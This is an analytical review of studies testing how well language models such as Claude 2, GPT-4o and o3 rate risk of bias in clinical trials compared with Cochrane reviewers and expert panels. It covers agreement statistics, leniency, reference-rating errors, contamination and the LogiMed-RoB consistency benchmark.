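Claude 2 and Cochrane's reviewers gave the same rating to 41 trials, when about 39 matches would be expected by chance. The little agreement they had beyond chance came from their ratings rarely being two steps apart.

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues compare Claude 2 favourably with human raters, using kappas that were calculated differently. Claude 2's kappa of 0.22 gives credit for near misses. The 0.16 for the four human raters in the study by Minozzi and colleagues is a Fleiss' kappa, which does not. Without that credit, Claude 2 scored 0.04. The samples differ, so this does not establish that the model was worse than a typical human rater, but it removes the suggestion that it was better.

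Agreement depends on the choice of trials as well as the model. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* cites two studies in which Kuitunen and colleagues tested GPT-4o. Kappa was 0.24 on 100 trials from high-impact journals and 0.43 on 61 trials in newborns. Taneri notes that the second study used RoB 1. A statement such as "GPT-4o has moderate agreement with human reviewers" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which trials, tool and reviewers were involved.

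### Whether the models are lenient or severe

Claude 2's overall ratings compare with Cochrane's as follows:

| | Cochrane: low | Cochrane: some concerns | Cochrane: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2: low | 18 | 17 | 4 |
| Claude 2: some concerns | 18 | 22 | 17 |
| Claude 2: high | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Claude 2 rated 38 trials more leniently than Cochrane did and 21 more severely. Of the 22 trials that Cochrane rated "high", it rated only one "high", a sensitivity of about 5%. It also rated half of Cochrane's low-risk trials "some concerns", so it tended to choose that middle category in general as well as to avoid "high".

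Claude 2 rarely rated trials "high" overall because it rarely gave that rating in individual domains. Only two of its 100 overall ratings clearly broke the rule for the overall rating, but just four of its 500 domain ratings were "high", compared with 28 from Cochrane. It was stricter than Cochrane on missing data, however, where it rated 28 trials "some concerns" and Cochrane gave that rating to five.

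In the test by Rose and colleagues, GPT-4o was more lenient than human reviewers in 30 of the 75 trials and more severe in seven. Of the 53 trials that the reviewers had rated "high", the model rated 28 "high", 13 "unclear" and 12 "low". It was given only the methods section of each paper, which may explain some of the missed flaws.

For the same model, GPT-4o, Taneri's abstract reports a sensitivity of 53% for high-risk trials and a specificity of 99%, but the two figures refer to different ratings. The 99% is for "low" and means that GPT-4o almost never rated a trial "low" when the reference did not. Specificity for "high" was 86%, so GPT-4o gave a "high" rating to 14% of the trials that the reference did not rate "high".

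The 53% sensitivity also conflicts with another table in the same article. According to that table's labels, Cochrane rated 27 trials "high", GPT-4o rated 40 "high", and they agreed on 21. Sensitivity would then be 78% (21 out of 27), and GPT-4o would be the more severe rater. A sensitivity of 53% (21 out of 40) would require the labels to be swapped, which would make GPT-4o the more lenient rater.

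The domain ratings in Taneri suggest that the labels for GPT-4o's and Cochrane's ratings are reversed, although the paper's text follows the labels as printed. Under those labels, Cochrane's reviewers rated 28 trials "high" for missing data but only 27 "high" overall. RoB 2 does not allow this, because a trial rated "high" in any domain must be rated "high" overall. Reviewers sometimes break the tool's rules, so this is not conclusive. Until someone checks the underlying data, the study is poor evidence about the direction of GPT-4o's errors.

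Nyrhi and colleagues tested several models on the same trials, which makes differences between the models easier to see. Their results for RoB 2 were:

| Model | Sensitivity for high risk | Specificity for high risk | Sensitivity for any concern | κ | AC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 55% | 78% | 96% | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 50% | 80% | 98% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Grok 3 | 20% | 89% | 94% | 0.09 | 0.30 |
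| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 5% | 99% | 47% | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Gemini Flash 2.0 has the highest kappa and AC2, but a review team that chose its model by kappa would have picked the one least able to find flawed trials. The percentages imply that the published reviews rated 20 of the 100 trials "high" risk. Gemini identified one of the 20 and wrongly flagged one other trial. The o3 model identified 11 but wrongly flagged 18 others, which lowered its agreement with the reviews.

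Nyrhi and colleagues conclude that the models flagged too many concerns. This fits o3, DeepSeek v3 and Grok 3, which rated most trials at least "some concerns", but not Gemini, which found no problem in more than half of the trials where reviewers had seen one. The percentages are uncertain because only 20 trials were high-risk. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is about 34% to 74% for o3 and about 1% to 24% for Gemini. These intervals do not overlap, so the difference between the two models is probably real.

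### Whether the model or the published rating was wrong

Scoring a model by how often it matches the published ratings counts every disagreement as the model's error. If the published ratings are right for 75 trials in 100, a perfect assessor will score 75%, and an assessor that repeats all the reviewers' mistakes will score 100%. Someone has to recheck the trials where the ratings differ to find out which rating was better.

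Eisele-Metzger and colleagues re-examined the 18 domain ratings where Claude 2 and Cochrane disagreed most, with one rating the risk of bias "low" and the other "high". Claude 2 had given the "low" rating in 16 of them. After reading the trial reports and the available protocols, the researchers agreed with Cochrane in six cases and with Claude 2 in none. They would have chosen "some concerns" in the other 12.

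In one of the six cases, a trial comparing telephone health coaching with usual care for people with lung disease, Claude 2 got the facts wrong. It stated that less than 5% of the outcome data were missing and rated the domain "low", whereas Cochrane had rated it "high". In fact, 17% of the coaching group had dropped out, compared with 4% under usual care, and quality-of-life data were available for only 75% of the coaching group. The people who dropped out were also more likely to smoke and to have more advanced disease.

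In another case, the recheck itself may have been too harsh on Cochrane. Two research assistants had enrolled the patients and also assigned them to groups, and Cochrane thought they could probably foresee the next assignment. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues agreed that concealment seemed to be lacking but preferred "some concerns" because the groups were similar at the start. Under RoB 2's rule, however, similar groups lead to that rating only when there is *no information* about concealment. Cochrane's "high" therefore follows from facts that both teams accepted.

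The recheck could also have favoured Cochrane. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues do not describe hiding which rating came from the model, and Cochrane Germany is one of their institutions. Still, favouritism alone would not easily explain the model's score of zero out of 18, especially as the researchers rejected Cochrane's rating in two-thirds of the cases.

Claude 2 and Cochrane differed on 173 of the 500 domain ratings. Besides the 18 conflicts, there were 155 differences of a single step. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues compared the written explanations for 50 of these, without returning to the trial reports. Some of the differences were about facts, as when Claude 2 described outcome assessors as blinded and Cochrane said that they knew the treatment. In others, Claude 2 and Cochrane agreed on the facts but differed over how much they mattered. For example, where patients knew their treatment,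 Claude 2 sometimes gave "some concerns" although Cochrane thought it unlikely that anyone had departed from the planned treatment as a result.

In a letter to the journal, *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, Sahu (2026) argues that a kappa of 0.22 could reflect either a poor model or noise in Cochrane's ratings, and asks how many of the disagreements came from human inconsistency. Sahu recommends a panel of experts who agree on their rules in advance and reach a consensus on each trial. Eisele-Metzger, Lieberum and colleagues (2026) replied in June, in *Response to: Five methodological considerations*, that their article had already discussed this limitation and that an expert panel would have required much more time and money. They consider Cochrane's ratings the best feasible reference because most Cochrane reviews are of high quality.

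Noise may help explain a low kappa, but it is a weaker explanation for errors that mostly go one way. Cochrane's reviewers used "high" 22 times and Claude 2 used it four times, a gap that random slips alone would not produce. A consistent difference in standards could produce it, though Claude 2's standard is not necessarily the wrong one. Cochrane's reviewers also used "high" more readily than the panel of Armijo-Olivo and colleagues did, so Claude 2 may seem lenient partly because Cochrane's reviewers were strict.

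The same doubt applies in reverse to Nyrhi and colleagues. Their reference ratings for RoB 2 did not come from Cochrane, and they did not check how the reviewers had made them. Reviewers outside Cochrane often misapply the tool. If the reviewers rated the trials in these six meta-analyses too leniently, some of the concerns in the ratings by o3 and DeepSeek v3 were justified.

A model's ratings can also change when it assesses the same trial again. Even at the setting that makes answers least random, Claude 2's three runs differed for 32 of the 100 trials. When Nyrhi and colleagues repeated each RoB 2 assessment in a new session, kappa between a model's first and second ratings was between 0.34 and 0.52. Claude 2's agreement with Cochrane was no better on the 68 trials where its three runs matched, so consistent ratings were not a sign of accuracy.

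Researchers can reduce doubt about the reference ratings by collecting a second set of human ratings for the same trials. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) compared o3's ratings of 50 trials with those of both the original reviewers and a separate panel.

### Unequal access to documents

The models had much less information than a Cochrane reviewer, who can read the full protocol, the supplementary files and other articles about the same trial, and can write to the investigators. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues supplied the main article and a shortened version of the protocol or registry entry, because the full protocols were often longer than the article and Claude 2 handled them badly. Taneri supplied only the published report. Rose and colleagues planned their study when ChatGPT could accept only about 3,000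 words, so they supplied only the methods section and kept to that plan after the limit rose. An assessor normally cannot learn from a methods section how many patients dropped out.

Sahu argues that human and AI assessors should have identical information, and that Claude 2 may have looked worse than it was because they did not. In their reply, Eisele-Metzger and colleagues concede a "slight imbalance". "Slight" seems an understatement for the domain on selection of the reported result, where the assessor has to compare the paper with an earlier plan. This domain had the lowest kappa in both their study (0.10) and Taneri's (0.20).

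The evidence suggests that missing documents explain only a little of the disagreement over the overall rating. Claude 2's agreement with Cochrane was about the same for the 16 trials that had no protocol or registry entry as for the others, although 16 trials are too few to rule out a difference.

Nyrhi and colleagues tested the question more directly. Their models failed to retrieve public protocols even after correctly identifying a trial's registration number, possibly because the researchers used the ordinary chat versions with no extra features switched on. Where a protocol was unavailable, the researchers replaced the model's rating for selective reporting with the reviewers' rating and recalculated the overall rating. Kappa for selective reporting rose as high as 0.96, as expected, since many of the reviewers' ratings were now being compared with themselves. The overall kappa is more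 informative, and it changed little. It was 0.05 for o3 and rose from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek v3. Most of the disagreement therefore had other causes.

A test that compares a model's reasoning with a person's should give both the same documents. A review team deciding whether to rely on a model should test it with the documents it will have in practice, even if that puts the model at a disadvantage.

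### Whether the model had already read the review

Language models learn from text that may include published reviews, so a model could match Cochrane's rating because that rating was in its training data. Researchers call this contamination. It raises a model's score, unlike the noisy reference and missing documents discussed above, which tend to lower it.

Eisele-Metzger and colleagues tried to prevent the model from recalling published ratings by describing RoB 2 in their main prompt without naming it. This probably helps less than it seems to, because the instructions came from the tool's official guidance, which may also have been in the model's training data, and the text of the article still identified the trial. Their shortest prompt, which they thought more likely to trigger recall, gave slightly more matches (47% against 41%) but a slightly lower kappa, so there is no clear sign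 that recall affected the results.

Rose and colleagues found that GPT-4o matched 79% of the human ratings for the randomisation process but only 51% of the overall ratings. Recall of published reviews could explain this gap, because Cochrane reviews that use RoB 1 print a rating for each domain, whereas an overall rating is not a standard part of the tool. But human raters also tend to agree more on randomisation than on most domains, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

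Contamination, where a model has seen the published ratings in its training data, is a bigger problem for high scores than for low ones, and it will grow as newer models train on more recent reviews. It is not a serious worry for the low scores in this section, because a model that had memorised Cochrane's ratings and used them would match them more than 41% of the time. The best safeguard is to test a model on reviews published after its training data ends.

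### Newer models

Sahu's last objection is that models change so quickly that any single test is soon out of date, and Eisele-Metzger and colleagues agree. Slow publication makes this worse. Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) finished their test on 29 trials in February 2025 and published it in September 2026 as *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*.

Newer models do not always agree more closely with published ratings. Eisele-Metzger and colleagues finished their main test a few days before Anthropic launched Claude 3, so in March 2024 they ran the same 100 trials through Claude 3 Opus with the step-by-step prompt. Kappa was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for Claude 2 with that prompt. In the study by Nyrhi and colleagues, o3 had a lower kappa than DeepSeek v3 with both tools, even though o3 was built for step-by-step reasoning.

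Nagao and Kawakita found a clearer improvement. They tested three models on 180 trials from reviews in the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology*, using a prompt containing the full RoB 2 rules. GPT-5 matched 60% to 62% of the overall ratings, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.40, while GPT-4o matched 45% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43%. All three models were tested with the same trials, prompt and reference ratings, so differences in the sample cannot explain GPT-5's lead. The models remained weak at judging selective reporting, with 47% to 51% agreement, and Nagao and Kawakita suggest this is because they could not check trial registries. GPT-5 has since been replaced, and a current model that can search those registries might do considerably better.

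## AI ratings compared with purpose-made expert ratings

Published ratings can contain clerical errors. When Lai, Lin and Liu compared OpenAI's o3-mini-high with Cochrane's ratings of 29 trials, they noticed a typing error that affected three of the five RoB 2 domains for one trial. They wrote to the review's authors, got no reply and kept the mistaken ratings in their reference standard. When they corrected the error in a separate analysis, the model's accuracy in the domain of deviations from intended interventions rose from 69% to 72% in its first round of ratings but fell from 83% to 79% in its second, because the second round had happened to match the mistake.

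Researchers can avoid this kind of problem by having experts rate the trials afresh, as Sahu recommends. Typically, three people rate each trial separately, discuss their differences and agree on a rating, ideally without seeing the published ratings or the model's. The panel applies one set of rules to every trial, whereas ratings gathered from 50 reviews reflect the conventions of 50 teams. Researchers can also give the panel and the model the same documents, and can interpret the model's score more easily if they measure how well the panel members agreed before discussion. If the new ratings are made after the model's training ended, the model cannot have learned them in training.

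A panel's consensus is still an opinion about a trial's bias, not a measurement of it. People who train together can share a questionable rule, as the intensively trained students in da Costa and colleagues' experiment did. If the researchers also write the panel's rules into the prompt, high agreement may show only that the model followed those rules. Panels are expensive, so most of these tests cover 50 trials or fewer. One larger test, *ROBoto2* (2025), compared models' ratings with RoB 2 ratings that experts had made by hand for 245 child-health trials.

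### Why an early test produced such high scores

Lai, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, reported scores that have been hard to match in later studies. In September and October 2023, they had ChatGPT and Claude rate 30 trials twice. ChatGPT agreed with the consensus of three senior experts 84.5% of the time and Claude 89.5%. Both models are long out of date, but how these figures were produced still matters because later papers use them for comparison.

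The tool was a version of RoB 1 that the CLARITY group had modified. It has ten items and no signalling questions. The possible answers are "definitely yes", "probably yes", "probably no" and "definitely no", with no middle category such as "unclear". Lai and colleagues merged these answers into low and high risk before scoring. Merging categories raises agreement without any change in the ratings. For example, in RoB 2 ratings of 50 trials published by Gandhi and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 and a human panel agreed on 46% of the trials. Agreement rises to 64% if "low" and "some concerns" count as one category, and to 74% if "some concerns" and "high" are merged instead.

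Five of the ten items ask about blinding, separately for patients, clinicians, data collectors, outcome assessors and data analysts. ChatGPT and Claude both averaged 93% on these five. On the other five, ChatGPT averaged 76% and Claude 86%. Half of the overall score therefore comes from variations on one question, which both models answered well.

A model could also have high accuracy on an item and still miss flaws. For missing outcome data, ChatGPT was right 78% of the time but identified only 17% of the cases the experts had rated high risk. Claude identified 42% of them.

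The prompt specified which answers to choose in common situations, using criteria set by the senior experts. The team revised it using five other trials until the output consistently matched the experts' ratings, but the models still did not always follow it. In 30 of the 38 errors on sequence generation, the model correctly stated that the paper did not describe how the investigators had produced the random sequence, but answered "probably yes" instead of the "probably no" that the prompt required. Lai and colleagues suggest that the word "random" in the paper biased the ratings towards low risk. Several later models have tended to make the opposite mistake and treat an undescribed method as a flaw.

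### The same AI ratings marked against Cochrane and a panel

In *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2025) compared one set of AI ratings with two sets of human ratings. They chose 40 trials from Cochrane reviews that had used RoB 2. Half came from reviews of the effect of assignment to an intervention, and half from reviews of the effect of adhering to one. Three trained reviewers rated the trials separately and then agreed on consensus ratings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each trial twice, in tests that ended in August 2024.

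| Domain | Cochrane and the panel match | Claude matches Cochrane | Claude matches the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | 80% | 75% | 85% |
| Deviations from intended interventions (assignment) | 85% | 58% | 65% |
| Missing outcome data | 85% | 70% | 84% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 68% | 68% | 76% |
| Selection of the reported result | 78% | 74% | 94% |
| **Overall (assignment)** | 85% | 58% | 65% |

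Claude's ratings were closer to the panel's than to Cochrane's in every domain, but this does not mean the panel's were more accurate. The panel read only the main text of each article, to match what the model could handle, while Cochrane's reviewers could also use protocols and supplementary files. This difference probably matters most for selection of the reported result. Huang, Lai and colleagues also adjusted their prompt on six other trials until Claude's answers met the panel's standard.

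The two human references differed most on measurement of the outcome, which Cochrane rated "low" in 32 trials and the panel in only 20. They disagreed mainly over trials where patients knew their treatment and reported their own symptoms, but the article described a blinded assessor. Some Cochrane reviewers based their rating on the blinded assessor, while the panel treated the patients as the assessors, which fits RoB 2 better. Cochrane was also more lenient on randomisation, partly because its reviewers assumed that an experienced trial network had concealed the assignments properly. RoB 2's guidance supports Cochrane on this point, so neither reference was better throughout.

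Claude's overall ratings for the assignment trials matched the panel's and Cochrane's less often than if it had rated every trial "some concerns" without reading the papers. The panel gave that rating to 15 of the 20 trials and Cochrane gave it to 12, so using it every time would have matched the panel for 75% of trials and Cochrane for 60%. Claude matched them for 65% and 58%, respectively.

Some of Claude's errors were factual. It quoted a statement that a psychologist had produced the randomisation list with Excel's random-number function, but then answered "no information" on whether the sequence was random. It also miscounted how many patients had joined and finished some trials, which led to wrong answers on later questions about missing data.

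In other cases, Claude did not apply RoB 2's rule to its own answers and tended towards "some concerns". Huang, Lai and colleagues therefore put its answers to the signalling questions into a spreadsheet that applied the rule. For the adherence trials, overall accuracy rose from 70% to 90% against both references. Both references rated all 20 of those trials "high", so the rise means that the output was "high" in 36 of 40 ratings instead of 28. An assessor who always answered "high" would have scored 100%, so these trials cannot show whether applying the rule also produces false alarms.

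The assignment trials are a better test because their ratings varied, and there the rule made little difference. Accuracy rose from 57.5% to 62.5% against Cochrane, which is two more matches in 40, and stayed at 65% against the panel. (One of the paper's tables swaps these two columns.)

The figures for the reported gain on deviations from intended interventions in the adherence trials also include at least one error. With the rule applied, the reported accuracy in that domain is 95% against the panel and 77.5% against Cochrane. But the panel and Cochrane gave the same rating to 19 of the 20 trials, so ratings that match the panel 95% of the time must match Cochrane at least 90% of the time.

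### Whether review authors rate trials too leniently

Gandhi and colleagues took one trial from each of 50 meta-analyses that had used RoB 2. Three of the paper's four authors formed a masked panel, meaning that they rated the trials without seeing the published ratings. They then had o3 rate the same trials in April and May 2025. The model rated 17 trials (34%) "high", the panel 11 (22%) and the original review authors six (12%). The full ratings, which the paper lists trial by trial, compare as follows:

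| | Panel: low | Panel: some concerns | Panel: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review authors: low | 12 | 13 | 3 |
| Review authors: some concerns | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Review authors: high | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| | | | |
| o3: low | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| o3: some concerns | 6 | 11 | 4 |
| o3: high | 2 | 10 | 5 |

The panel was more severe than the review authors in 19 trials and more lenient in four, a split too lopsided to plausibly be due to chance. The evidence on "high" ratings alone is much weaker. The panel gave that rating to six trials that the authors had rated lower, and the reverse happened once, which could easily be due to chance.

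Gandhi and colleagues suggest that review authors have an incentive to be lenient, because trials rated low-risk make a review's conclusions look more certain. They did not test this, and there are other possible explanations. The panel may have been too strict, or review authors may have had information from investigators that the panel lacked. The two groups may also have rated different results from the same trial, since the article does not describe how the panel chose which result to assess.

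The review authors rated three trials "low" that the panel rated "high", and these trials show how hard it can be to tell which rating is right. In one, the review authors had rated a domain "high", so RoB 2 required "high" overall and their "low" was a mistake. In the other two, the panel had rated three domains "some concerns" and decided that together these justified "high", which RoB 2 allows but does not require.

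Not all published ratings are lenient. In the physical therapy trials studied by Armijo-Olivo and colleagues, Cochrane's reviewers used "high" about twice as often as the outside panel did. In the study by Huang, Lai and colleagues, Cochrane and the panel gave similar overall ratings. The result from Gandhi and colleagues is based on a single panel and 50 trials, and is best read as a warning about RoB 2 ratings in the general medical literature.

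Even so, o3 appears less severe when compared with the panel than with the review authors. With the ratings scored 0, 1 and 2, its average was 0.54 higher than the review authors' but only 0.18 higher than the panel's, so two-thirds of its apparent severity came from the choice of reference. The same could be true of the test by Nyrhi and colleagues, where o3 also looked too severe against published RoB 2 ratings.

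There is little evidence that o3 spotted the flaws that review authors overlooked. The panel agreed with only five of o3's 17 "high" ratings, and o3 gave lower ratings to six of the 11 trials that the panel rated "high". The review authors also identified five of those 11, with one false alarm compared with o3's 12. Among the 28 trials that the review authors had rated "low", o3 was only slightly more likely to give a worse rating when the panel had done so too. It gave worse ratings to 12 of the 16 trials that the panel also rated worse, and to seven of the 12 that the panel left at "low". In one trial from 2020, o3 rated four of the five domains "high", although the panel and the review authors had both rated all five "low".

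The prompt probably contributed to this, because it limited o3 to what the paper reported and ruled out extrapolation, which goes against RoB 2's guidance. Half of the 12 "high" ratings that the panel did not share included a "high" for randomisation, a domain where papers often leave out details. The panel also looked up registry entries. o3 could search the web, but Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the instruction made it less likely to do so, and they did not record how often it found a protocol.

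Before discussion, the panel members agreed with each other fairly well, with a weighted kappa of 0.56 for the overall rating. Kappa was 0.36 between the panel and the review authors, 0.23 between the panel and o3, and 0.14 between o3 and the review authors. The 95% confidence interval for o3 and the panel is 0.00 to 0.43, so it is unclear whether o3 agreed with the panel less than the review authors did.

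### A sample with almost no high-risk studies

Observational studies of chemical exposure pose different problems from trials, because researchers don't assign people to be exposed. Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5-mini on 128 studies of PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. They used the Navigation Guide, an environmental research tool that rates risk of bias as "low", "probably low", "probably high" or "high". Two experienced reviewers separately rated each study in eight domains, copied out the passages they had relied on and then reached a consensus. The model received those passages and the reviewers' written guidance, but not the whole paper, so that its judgement was tested separately from its ability to find the evidence.

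GPT-5-mini exactly matched the consensus rating in 64.5% of cases, was more severe in 32.6% and was more lenient in 2.9%. Of the 1,007 consensus ratings, 924 were "low", 58 "probably low", 25 "probably high" and none "high". Because no rating can be more lenient than "low", the model could only err towards severity in most cases, so the small share of lenient errors is little evidence that it seldom overlooks flaws.

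In the published counts, there were 83 cases where GPT-5-mini could have erred in either direction. It matched the consensus in 35 of them, was more lenient in 29 and more severe in 19. It rated ten of the 25 "probably high" cases as "low" or "probably low". So the model was harsher than the reviewers on sound studies, marking down a third of them, but not on doubtful ones. The sample contained no seriously flawed studies, so the test did not measure how the model would handle one.

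The lopsided sample also distorts the comparison with humans. An assessor who rated everything "low" would have matched the consensus 92% of the time. The two reviewers gave the same rating 81% of the time, and the model matched the consensus less often than that. Yet the model's kappa with the consensus was 0.20, higher than the reviewers' kappa of 0.14 with each other. Gwet's AC2 puts them in the expected order (0.96 for the reviewers and 0.88 for the model), but it makes agreement look nearly perfect in both cases.

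Adam and colleagues also had the model choose its own passages from the full papers. Exact agreement rose to 74%, but kappa for whether the rating fell on the low or the high side dropped from 0.24 to 0.08. The most likely explanation is that the model rated more studies "low", which raises exact agreement in a sample where nearly all studies are low.

A subject expert then re-examined the 85 cases where the model and the consensus fell on opposite sides. The expert agreed with the reviewers in 40, sided with the model in 26 and chose a rating in between in 19. By the expert's judgment, the human consensus was at least partly wrong in about half of these clearest disagreements. The model did relatively well on confounding, where the expert sided with it in nine of 14 cases, and badly on blinding, where the expert sided with it in none of six. In several of the blinding cases, the model had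 marked studies down although knowledge of the exposure was unlikely to affect the outcome.

The expert knew which rating came from the model, and the explanations may have swayed the verdict in either direction. Nobody rechecked the cases where the model and the reviewers agreed, so any mistakes they shared remain in the reference. Still, the AI did better in this recheck than in the one by Eisele-Metzger and colleagues, who sided with Claude 2 in none of 18 cases.

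Missing information accounted for about 40% of the conflicts. When a paper did not describe its methods, the reviewers tended to assume they were acceptable, while the model marked the study down. In the domain on selective reporting, 52 of the 54 milder disagreements arose because the paper did not mention a protocol written in advance.

### Tests with simpler tools, other study types and weaker references

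In *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models*, Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues (2026) tested four models with ROBUST-RCT in May 2025. They compared the models' ratings with the consensus of three medical students, which is reasonable for a tool designed for junior reviewers but is hardly an expert standard. Agreement with that consensus (AC2) was 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.65 for Qwen3, 0.60 for GPT-4-turbo and 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1, which was clearly more severe than the students. Fleiss' kappa among the students was 0.49, which is not comparable with the AC2 figures. The sample was only nine trials with six judgements each.

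*Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* (Xia, Lai and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Moonshot-v1 were right 81% to 83% of the time on 30 cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time. The models used a modified version of the Newcastle-Ottawa Scale, a checklist for such studies, scored as a two-way choice. Three methodologists finalised the reference ratings after comparing their first ratings with those of the models and of Cochrane reviews, and rechecking the papers where these differed. They could correct their own mistakes this way, but they could also drift towards the models' answers, and they would not catch errors that all the sources shared. Although this process could have favoured the models, GPT-4o identified only 55% of the studies with a high-risk selection of participants, while Moonshot-v1 identified 92%.

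*Integrating large language models in systematic reviews*, by Hasan, Saadi and colleagues, reports an early case study comparing GPT-4 with human reviewers on ROBINS-I. Gandhi and colleagues cite the agreement as 61%. In 2026, a team that included Wang, Murad and Rajjo published a study of newer models, which Adam and colleagues identify as GPT-5.2 Instant, Gemini 3 Fast and Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers started with 171 non-randomised studies that two human teams had already rated, and kept only the ratings on which both teams agreed. They scored a model only where two runs of it gave the same answer.

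Both restrictions should remove difficult cases and raise the scores. Even so, Gemini matched the overall human rating only 40% of the time and GPT 23%. Claude's agreement ranged from 14% to 69%. These are the worst results in this group of tests. Noisy human ratings are unlikely to explain them, since two teams had reached each rating, but the teams could have shared a convention that the models lacked. The reported agreement coefficients also need checking. Gwet's AC1 for Gemini's overall ratings is reported as 0.67, but AC1 without partial credit cannot exceed the raw agreement, which was 0.40.

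Lai, Lin and Liu scored o3-mini-high against Cochrane's published RoB 2 ratings, merging "some concerns" and "high" into one category. In tests between December 2024 and February 2025, the model got the overall rating right for 79% of trials in the first round and 86% in the second. Nine of its ten errors in the overall rating were too harsh and only one was too lenient, even though it missed 26 of 62 concerns in individual domains. This is probably because a concern in any one domain raises the overall rating, so the model could miss the real flaw, flag something else and still get the overall rating right.

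### Whether the models repeat their own ratings

| Test | Model | Repeated runs that gave the same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | ChatGPT; Claude (2023) | 84%; 87% |
| Huang, Lai and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85% |
| Lai, Lin and Liu | o3-mini-high | 89% |
| Xia and colleagues | GPT-4o; Moonshot-v1; DeepSeek-V3 | 97%; 94%; 93% |
| Wang and colleagues | Claude; Gemini; GPT | 80–98%; 77–100%; 71–96%, depending on domain |
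| Adam and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 62% (all five runs identical) |

Most of these figures compare two runs, and several are for a two-way choice, which makes a match easier. Adam and colleagues required five runs to match on a four-level scale, so their lower figure does not show that GPT-5-mini was less stable than the older models. Stability in their test depended heavily on the question. All five runs matched for 90% of the ratings on conflicts of interest, which a paper usually declares, but for only 32% of those on selection bias.

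Taking the most common answer from the five runs left exact agreement with the consensus at 64%. Voting removes random variation between runs, so most of the model's disagreement with the reviewers must have come from something that persisted across runs. Similarly, in the ROBINS-I test, Claude repeated its own ratings more reliably than GPT did, but Wang and colleagues still describe it as poorly aligned with the human reviewers.

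## Benchmarks that test the steps of the judgement

Scoring a model by how many of its ratings match the reference gives it credit for every match, however it reached the rating. *RoBuster* (Dhrangadhariya, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ten physiotherapy trials. For one trial, the model correctly answered that the allocation sequence was random, which would count as a match, but the passage it cited did not describe the randomisation method.

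A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with reference answers that researchers can use to test any model. Some risk-of-bias benchmarks also include reference answers for the intermediate steps, so researchers can check whether a model reached a correct rating by using the right passage and the right rule.

### What LogiMed-RoB measures

Huang and colleagues published LogiMed-RoB, the most detailed of these benchmarks, in September 2026. It covers 860 trials, and they ran ten models on it. One part uses 626 RoB 2 assessments of results from 201 trials to check whether a model follows the tool's rules. The other part uses RoB 1 ratings of 659 trials to check whether the model finds the evidence.

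Suppose a trial of a sleep course randomises 200 people, and 30 never return the final questionnaire. The first RoB 2 question on missing data is whether data were available for nearly everyone. If the answer is "yes", the assessor skips the other three questions and rates the domain "low" risk of bias. If the answer is "no", the second question is whether there is evidence that the missing data did not bias the result. If there is none, the third is whether people's sleep could have affected whether they replied, and if it could, the fourth is whether it probably did. An assessor who answers "no", "no", "yes" and "probably no" rates the domain "some concerns".

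LogiMed-RoB checks three kinds of consistency:

| Measure | What has to match | A failure in the sleep trial |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic consistency | The questions the model skips and the ones its earlier answers tell it to skip | It answers "yes" to the first question, then answers the second anyway |
| Domain consistency | The model's own rating of a domain and the rating that the rule derives from its answers | It gives the four answers above, then rates the domain "low" |
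| Aggregation consistency | The overall rating and the worst domain rating | Its worst domain is "some concerns", but it rates the result "low" overall |

None of these measures compares the model's answers with the trial report or with an expert's rating, so a model that wrongly answers "yes" to the first question, skips the rest and rates the domain "low" counts as perfectly consistent.

A model can also answer inconsistently without affecting its rating. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, assessing a calcium trial, answered "no information" when asked whether there was evidence that missing data had not biased the result. It then answered the next question, which applies only after a "no". LogiMed-RoB counts this as a violation, but a "no" would have led to the same rating.

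### Why the whole chain fails so often

| Model | Skipping rules followed | Domain ratings that fit the answers | Overall ratings that fit the domains | Whole chain consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 18.9% |
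| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 0% |

The figures in the last column are so low because a single error fails the whole assessment. Ten of RoB 2's 22 questions depend on earlier answers. A model that handles each of these correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get all ten right in 0.989¹⁰, or about 89.5%, of assessments. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all ten right in 89.0% of assessments.

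The domain ratings are a larger source of error. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings fitted its own answers 95% of the time for randomisation, 58% for deviations from the intended interventions, 88% for missing data, 97% for outcome measurement and 99% for selective reporting. The product of these rates is 47%, almost exactly the share of assessments in which all five ratings fitted. Without the domain on deviations, the product would be 81%. Most of the fall for the best model therefore comes from one domain, although Huang and colleagues describe a "catastrophic" build-up of errors across steps.

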